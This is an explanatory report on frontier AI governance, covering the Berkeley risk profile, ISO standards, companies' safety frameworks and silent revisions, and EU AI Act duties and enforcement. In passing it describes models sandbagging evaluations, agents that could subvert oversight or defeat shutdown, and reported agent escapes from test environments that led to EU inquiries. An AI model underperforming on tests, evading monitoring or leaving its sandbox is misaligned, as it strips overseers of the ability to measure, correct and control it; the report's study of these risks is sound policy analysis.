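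A low score may also mean that the model performed below its real ability during the test. Researchers call this sandbagging, and version 1.1 of the profile has expanded guidance on it. The company therefore tries harder to bring out the ability, for example by fine-tuning a copy of the model on related material. Even if the result stays below the threshold, the company keeps the risk on its register because it has not measured the risk well enough to dismiss it (Measure 3.2).

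The company does not release the model as it stands. It adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions, and repeats the study while the red team tries to get around them. The upper end of the estimate is still above 10 points, so the company holds the release and recruits more participants. After the larger study shows a gain safely below the threshold, it offers the model to a small group of customers through an online service, which allows it to withdraw access later. It widens access only after enough time has passed without serious harm.

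If the company also wanted to publish the weights, Barrett and colleagues would have it complete this limited release first, then wait until it was confident it could manage the remaining risks. This condition is demanding for a highly capable model because users can remove many safeguards from published weights. If the safeguards had failed and the risk were catastrophic, the AI RMF itself advises safely stopping both development and deployment until the company could manage the risk.

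Finally, the company documents the safeguards it considered, how it compared them and why it chose the ones it did. Most of this can go into the model's system card, a public report on the model's tests and limits. The company may leave out details that would help an attacker, especially if it shares them with auditors. It should also publish the threshold before it has the test results, so that outsiders can tell it didn't choose the threshold to fit them.

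### Testing the profile on released models

Barrett and colleagues used public documents to assess GPT-4 and three other models in 2023, and repeated the assessment with newer models for version 1.1.

The ratings reflect disclosure more than conduct. An "unclear" rating can mean that a developer never did the work, or did it but kept the results private. A developer can also improve its rating by writing fuller reports without changing how it builds models. The people who wrote the profile also did the scoring, and they may read a vague passage the way they had in mind when they wrote the guidance. Independent raters with access to internal records would assess developers more accurately.

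The exercise still helps identify the steps for which a developer has offered no public evidence. It cannot show that companies that follow the profile cause less harm, because that would require comparing them with companies that do not.

### The profile for AI agents

Version 1.1 left AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for a later edition, but Berkeley has instead covered them in a separate document. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. They argue that model-centred methods cannot adequately address systems that make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, so a developer that tests only single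 answers will miss the danger.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts the profile's list of risks, which includes self-replication and the subversion of human oversight, but objects that the proposed controls assume that the conditions they should address are absent. For example, if an agent can interfere with its own supervision, a shutdown procedure that relies on that supervision may fail when the developer needs it. The developer would have to test the procedure against an agent that is trying to defeat it. The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since issued their own voluntary advice on agents that exceed their instructions during training and testing, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

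### The ISO standards

Companies that operate in many countries often prefer international standards to a US framework. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published two relevant standards in 2023. One of them, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing AI risks and adapts ISO's general risk-management standard, ISO 31000. A company that follows it identifies and analyses risks, compares them with its own criteria, treats those that are too high and keeps monitoring. Barrett and colleagues designed their profile to work with either ISO/IEC 23894 or the AI RMF, and a supporting document links their guidance to the ISO/IEC standard's clauses.

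ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which a company controls its AI work. An outside body can audit a company against these requirements and issue a certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. Unlike the profiles, certification gives customers an outside check that the management system exists and operates.

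But the auditor certifies the management system, not the model. In the worked example, a company could earn a certificate with a threshold of either 10 or 30 points if it had a proper process for setting and reviewing the number. ISO/IEC 42001 also applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, so it lacks the Berkeley profile's detailed advice on staged release and dangerous capabilities. A frontier developer could reasonably use both.

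### How much does a profile constrain a developer?

The Berkeley profile's guidance fills nearly 60 pages and refers readers to NIST's Playbook, AI 600-1 and separate cybersecurity standards. Barrett and colleagues have written a short Quick Guide and named nine minimum steps, and they expect the costs for application builders to be minimal. That is a fair response to concerns about the profile's length for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The minimum steps also make selective compliance easier to spot, because a developer that claims to follow the profile but has set no risk threshold has not completed them.

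Verification is a more serious weakness. The profile recommends independent auditing, among other controls, but the developer decides whether to have an audit, whom to hire and how much the auditor sees. The profile is presented as soft law that regulators can draw on when they write binding rules, and Barrett and colleagues argued in 2023 that regulators need the authority and resources to enforce such standards. Whether a profile has any legal effect in the meantime depends on the statutes and contracts that refer to it.

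The developer also chooses its own risk tolerance. It can follow every procedural step and still set a threshold so high that no model will cross it. The AI RMF recommends halting work when catastrophic risks are present, but the developer judges whether they are present and when it has managed them well enough to resume.

The industry associations that wrote to the Department of Commerce regard this flexibility as an advantage, because a voluntary, non-prescriptive framework can work across industries and countries. Their argument is reasonable where a company suffers much of the harm from its mistakes. A bank that tolerates too many errors in its credit model, for example, will lose money on bad loans. But a frontier developer is in a different position, because most victims of a biological attack would have no connection with the company and no say in its risk threshold. Barrett and colleagues'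 2023 proposals would limit the developer's discretion by writing criteria for unacceptable risk into mandatory standards.

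## What have developers promised in their own safety frameworks?

A safety framework contains a company's own promises. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily, but laws in the EU and several US states now build on them, so their wording matters more than it did.

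### The Seoul commitments

The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit. On the summit's opening day, 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them, and also Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

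In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, reproduced by AGORA (2024), companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, to assess whether a model had reached those thresholds, and to explain in advance how they would respond. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

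Governments and other "trusted actors" may advise on the thresholds, but each company chooses its own and judges whether a model has crossed them. The text names no outside body to check compliance and sets no penalty. A company may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree that outweighs the public benefit. It may revise its approach as the science develops if it publicly explains the changes and its reasons. In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

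METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, counted three developers with detailed policies of this kind in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found twelve. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories. The other two are Magic and Nvidia; the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, do not appear in Zhu's collection, which dates from a year and a half after the deadline.

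### Threshold, test and response

Most frameworks are based on if-then commitments. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would call for stronger protection. The developer tests for that ability and, if the result is positive, carries out a response it chose beforehand. The table gives one example from each of the three oldest frameworks. The OpenAI example comes from the April 2025 version, and the Google DeepMind example comes from the September 2025 version, which Google DeepMind revised again in April 2026 (version 3.1).

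| Framework | Example of a threshold | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Capability evaluations, which the company discusses in a Risk Report every three to six months | Filters on questions and answers, access controls, red-teaming and protection of the model's weights |
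| OpenAI, version 2 | "High": the model meaningfully helps such people to create known biological or chemical threats | Automated evaluations, with deeper expert studies where needed | Sufficient safeguards before release; at the higher "Critical" level, during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | People have used the model to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates | "Early warning" evaluations, meant to flag a model before it reaches the level | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and tighter security |

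Some thresholds are hard to test even when they contain numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes one for automated AI research. It is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). To detect a doubling, the company must first estimate how quickly AI would have progressed without help from AI, which nobody can observe directly.

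Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, can also request a review.

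### How specific are the promises?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who oversees the work.

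Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median, using only commitments that companies had already put in writing.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
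| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks beyond familiar ones such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. On important decisions such as pausing development, many used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" and did not specify who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

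Like Barrett and colleagues' ratings of released models, these scores measure what companies have written, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their benchmark comes from a risk-management proposal that three of the six authors had co-written. It is demanding because it applies the standards of industries with decades of practice to one that is a few years old. A score of 34% therefore does not mean that Anthropic manages a third of its risks. Comparing companies is more informative because the same criteria apply to all of them.

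The scores are also dated. By Zhu's September 2026 count, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI had all issued new versions of their frameworks since the assessment. A new assessment might raise or lower their scores, especially Anthropic's, because it has rewritten its policy almost entirely.

### What developers leave out when they revise

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive safety framework versions from seven companies, tracing 710 commitments and recording whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added each one. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a promise without changing its strength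 is not.

Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change was announced if a reader of that account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account pointed only to the general group of commitments, and silent if it did not point to the change at all. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

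Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30% (118 of 392).

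xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. One, in June 2026, contained 44 material changes. The company replaced a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a test with general criteria for acceptable risk. If Zhu's search was complete, xAI has not kept its Seoul promise to explain such changes publicly.

Most changes to existing commitments loosened them. Across all twelve pairs, companies materially changed 306 commitments and weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of them (75%). They also added 173 new commitments, and including these lowers the share to about 48%. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, however, strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened.

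Some companies openly announced weaker commitments. Meta's changelog records that its response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Others were less clear. Google DeepMind's research threshold had referred to a substantial acceleration of AI progress, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. The company replaced this with "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models, but version 2 of its framework contains only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covers this change.

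On the strict measure, 70% of weakened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore left weakened commitments out of their changelogs entirely about as often as strengthened ones, but they more often mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment without making clear that it had become weaker. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since changelog writers may simply prefer to describe the changes they are proud of.

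Writing more about a revision did not reliably make its changes clearer. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy but clearly identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. The best remedy was a redline, a copy that marks every edit, which Anthropic has published for each later revision. Anthropic described version 3.1 as two clarifications and some smaller edits, while Zhu counted four weakened commitments and one new one. The redline showed all five changes, two of which were hard to find from the changelog and version history alone.

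The study's most serious limitation is that no person other than Zhu independently coded the changes. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, and Claude models also checked reliability, although Anthropic makes Claude and many of the commitments came from its policy. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases but had also written the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. Two other Claude models agreed closely with the final codes on which changes were material. They agreed less on whether a change had been announced, with a reliability score of about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions.

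When Zhu re-examined the coding, the strict rate fell only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Counting by section instead of by commitment also changes the result, giving a strict rate of 49%. The finding that many changes are hard to identify from a company's own account is therefore fairly secure, but the exact percentages are not. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is less certain because there are only 54 strengthenings, including just two for OpenAI.

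### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

The most disputed revision took effect on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

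Anthropic had already loosened its pause commitment once. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with its models. In October 2024, version 2.0 allowed it to act promptly to reduce the risk with interim measures instead. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. Version 2.2 still made a narrower promise to pause the training of certain models until the required security was in place, but version 3.0 removed that promise.

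Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement, the first of which was scientific. The company had expected its thresholds to produce clear evidence that could persuade governments and competitors to act, but its models entered a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

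The second reason was that the US federal government had moved towards competitiveness and growth rather than safety rules. The third was that one company alone might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models. Anthropic cited a conclusion by the research organisation RAND that the strongest level of protection against theft by the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written easier requirements for itself, but argued that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

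In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay development as needed if it has a significant lead, but only until it believes it has lost that lead.

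Holden Karnofsky, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He describes the old text fairly, but this also means the original pledge was weaker than many readers had assumed.

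Stelling and colleagues had criticised this kind of reasoning two months earlier, when they found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. They warned that if each company accepts a risk because others are already taking it, the whole industry's standards could weaken over time. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework already allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework let the company consider its competitors' risks in release decisions. With Anthropic's change, all three leading developers had a clause that took competitors into account, and none had made an unconditional promise to stop that the others could rely on.

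Anthropic's policy contains some protection against this. The company must acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even when it believes it adds little to them. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. These steps make the company's reasoning more visible, but they do not restore a point at which it must stop. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and others race ahead without strong protections, had not yet arisen. It gave up the pledge before anyone could see whether competitors would follow a pause.

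In mid-November, Anthropic's version history listed version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, as the latest. The four revisions after 3.0 made smaller changes, some tightening the policy and others loosening it, but none restored the pause pledge. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, as the policy had previously promised.

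When Zhu assembled the September 2026 collection, OpenAI had not replaced its April 2025 framework, but it had added a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026.

### How much flexibility does immature science justify?

Developers have good reasons to keep some freedom to revise their frameworks. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were mostly chatbots; by 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks. Rigid rules can also penalize harmless lapses. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had broken its own policy by completing evaluations three days late, because its staff wanted more time to improve the tests. It had also promised to show that a model would remain safe through a sixfold increase in scale, but found that it could not predict this with confidence using existing methods. A company may learn less about its model if it must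 use an outdated test instead of a better one.

But the same uncertainty gives a developer room to move a threshold as its models approach it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its new Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its policy's threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The timing does not prove that the judgment led to the replacement, and Anthropic had disclosed its doubts. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether the company changed the rule because it was badly designed or because it was about to become difficult to comply with.

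Immature science can explain only some of the weaknesses in these frameworks. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how much a model helps an attacker, which may be why even the companies' best practices combined score just 39% on analysing risks. But companies don't need better science to appoint a risk officer, involve internal auditors or state who can halt a release. Other industries have done these things for decades, and governance is where the median AI company falls furthest behind its peers' best practices.

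Developers should therefore have considerable freedom over how they test a model and where they set a threshold, but much less over who reviews the result and what they tell the public. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether it became stronger or weaker. A company could still abandon a promise, but the public would know. This would take little work, since a company that revises its framework already has both versions of the text.

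## What does the EU AI Act require of general-purpose model providers?

The AI Act turns much of what developers promise in their safety frameworks into legal duties. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Both articles have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before that date comply.

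### Duties for every provider

Every provider must write technical documentation about its model and keep it up to date. An annex to the Act lists the required contents, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the sources of its training data, the computation used in training, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must give the documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but does not have to publish it.

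The provider must also give information to companies that want to build on the model. For example, a firm that plans to use the model to sort job applications needs to know where it is unreliable before the firm can meet its own duties as the provider of a high-risk system. The model's provider may withhold trade secrets.

The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has reserved its rights. A newspaper, for example, can reserve the rights to its online articles in a form that software can read. The provider's policy must explain how it will detect and respect such reservations. According to the Act's preamble, the duty applies wherever the training took place, so a company that trains a model in Texas should still follow EU copyright rules if it wants to sell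 the model in Europe.

The provider must also publish a summary of the content used to train its model, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The summary lists the main datasets and the internet domains from which the provider collected the most material, normally the top 10% by volume. It does not list individual works, so a novelist could learn that a provider had collected text from a site of pirated books, but not whether her own novel was included.

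Open-source providers that qualify for the Act's exemption can skip the two sets of documentation, but still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Most providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

### Additional duties for models with systemic risk

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the compute threshold or will meet it. Article 55 then requires the company to:

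- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks by red teams
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against theft and attack

The article does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is unacceptable, or how well a company must protect its model. The Code of Practice provides some of these details.

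### The three chapters of the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code, and its final version appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three separately authored chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few providers of models with systemic risk.

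The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. Signatories keep earlier versions of the completed form for ten years and normally answer a downstream company's request for further information within 14 days.

Under the Copyright chapter, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect training data and to avoid websites that authorities have identified as persistent infringers. They also agree to obey robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should not access. They agree to take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and to name a contact for complaints from rights holders. The Code does not cover the public training summary, so even companies that sign every chapter must complete the Commission's template separately.

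The Safety and Security chapter is much longer and contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments. It follows the same general sequence as the voluntary profiles, from finding a risk to deciding whether to proceed, but the results go to a regulator.

### From the framework to the model report

Suppose a company that has signed the *Code of Practice* (2025) is training a model that can write and run software unsupervised, and worries that the model could break into corporate networks. The company and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the Code's final text.

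The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier would require, and the date by which the company expects its models to reach the next tier. The framework also sets points during development that trigger quick tests, such as each doubling of training compute. The company sends the complete framework to the AI Office within five working days of confirming it.

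Each signatory must next identify the systemic risks its model could pose. It must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over the model and harmful manipulation of people. It must also search for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The company then writes scenarios, such as criminals using the model to shut down a hospital or the model leaving its test environment without being told to.

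To analyse these risks, the company studies past attacks, interviews experts and has the model attack simulated networks. It estimates how likely each scenario is and how much harm would follow. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part, but the Code lets a company do without them if the new model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

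The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code requires a safety margin because tests can miss abilities. Suppose the company's framework defines a dangerous tier as breaking into five out of ten simulated networks and sets a margin of two. The company must then treat a model that breaks into four as having reached the tier, and may continue to develop, use or release it only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic, which withdrew its own pause pledge in February 2026, accepted this condition by signing the Code. Companies still choose their tiers and margins, as they do in voluntary frameworks, but the AI Office can see their reasons and challenge them.

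If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. These safeguards can include filtering the training data, limiting access and modifying the model's behaviour, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The company also sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it must be able to resist, including criminal groups and its own staff. The Code relaxes the security measures for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

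Before releasing a model, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report that describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the outside evaluations. The report must explain why the provider considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. For its most capable models, the provider normally updates the report at least every six months. The provider can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.

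### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a company to decide who handles each part of this process. Its first measure divides the work into four responsibilities, and the Code suggests suitable people for each.

| Responsibility | Task | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A risk or audit committee of the board |
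| Ownership | Manage a model's risks and respond to serious incidents | The head of research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | A chief risk officer who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

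In the hacking example, the head of research owns the risk and wants to finish the model. The chief risk officer, who has no product deadline, can question the safety margin, and the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. This structure resembles the "three lines of defence" in the Berkeley profile and gives internal auditors the role that Stelling and colleagues found missing from many company frameworks. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

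The second measure requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team cannot finish its tests if the research team is using all the chips. The third measure concerns risk culture. For example, managers should make it safe for employees to question a release and should tell them each year how to report concerns.

In October 2026 the Commission published a report on how to interpret this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It concentrates on the four responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets the wording according to its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and considers the EU principle of proportionality. It then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers priorities and a detailed checklist. Signatories had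 already been working with the text for fifteen months, so the report is more useful for future compliance than it was for companies that had already set up their risk teams.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The Commission did not explain why the number was lower. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in another way that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties. Meta was not on the list, nor were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

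The Commission promised signatories to the code of practice less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned in July 2025 that departures from existing copyright law, slow approvals or the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

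Meta refused to sign the Code that month because, Joel Kaplan said, it created legal uncertainty for developers and some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said it supported the safety chapter but considered other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach.

A year later, Reinisch (2026) announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta would join a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. That code helps companies comply with Article 50 of the Act, which concerns what users see. It does not affect Meta's duties under Articles 53 and 55.

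### Powers and fines

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can first demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. For this, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an online interface or to its source code. Under Article 93, it can then tell the provider to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

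Article 101 allows fines for breaking the Act's duties, giving misleading information, denying access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently. The ceiling is:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of annual worldwide turnover

For a provider with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is €9 million. The fixed amount is higher, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or 5% of turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. An actual fine could be much lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It also takes into account commitments the company made under the Code.

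### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information under Article 91 within a month, to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Reports date these requests to either 24 or 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

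The companies with missing training summaries also had to explain how they complied with copyright law. According to Mondaq, these companies had not taken part in the AI Office's informal compliance talks. Providers of models with systemic risk received further questions about Article 55, including how they used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". The title is misleading because Article 91 obliges model providers to answer.

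The office can also learn of problems from outsiders. The European Commission announced that people who work with a provider can report violations through a secure Whistleblower Tool, and that companies that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. Anyone can use the general Complaint Tool to complain about providers of AI systems that the office supervises, such as a chatbot under its supervision, but the tool is not designed for complaints about the underlying model.

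### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission soon had more specific questions about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had told officials about the incidents before they became public, according to Euronext. In September, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

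Reports differ on the date of the next step, the Commission's questions about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates them to October. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent them the previous Friday, 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her directly, so the November date has better support.

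The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a reporting duty will miss some incidents even when companies are honest.

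On 24 November, OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission's requests for information, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the answers. It had not announced a fine or a restriction on either company's models.

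Any such case would have to overcome some lawyers' argument that the Act's exemption for research and testing before release covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

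The Commission could also argue from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks that come from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could answer that Article 55 covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. This defence would be weaker for any model that a company was already selling in Europe when it ran the test. Both companies have also signed the Code, which covers development and internal use, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act.

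### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025, executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but did not change the main duties for general-purpose models or their dates. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during the negotiations that the proposed delay did not directly affect the enforcement powers in Articles 91 to 93 either.

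Developers that sell their own products did face several changes. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. OpenAI, for example, would generally deal with the same office about both GPT-5 and ChatGPT. The office can now also carry out inspections and impose periodic penalty payments, which add up until a company complies.

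The Omnibus also bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A provider of a general image generator can break the ban even if it didn't design the product for this purpose. According to Legal 500, it is enough that users can foreseeably and easily produce such material and that the system lacks adequate safeguards.

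### Objections from industry and civil society

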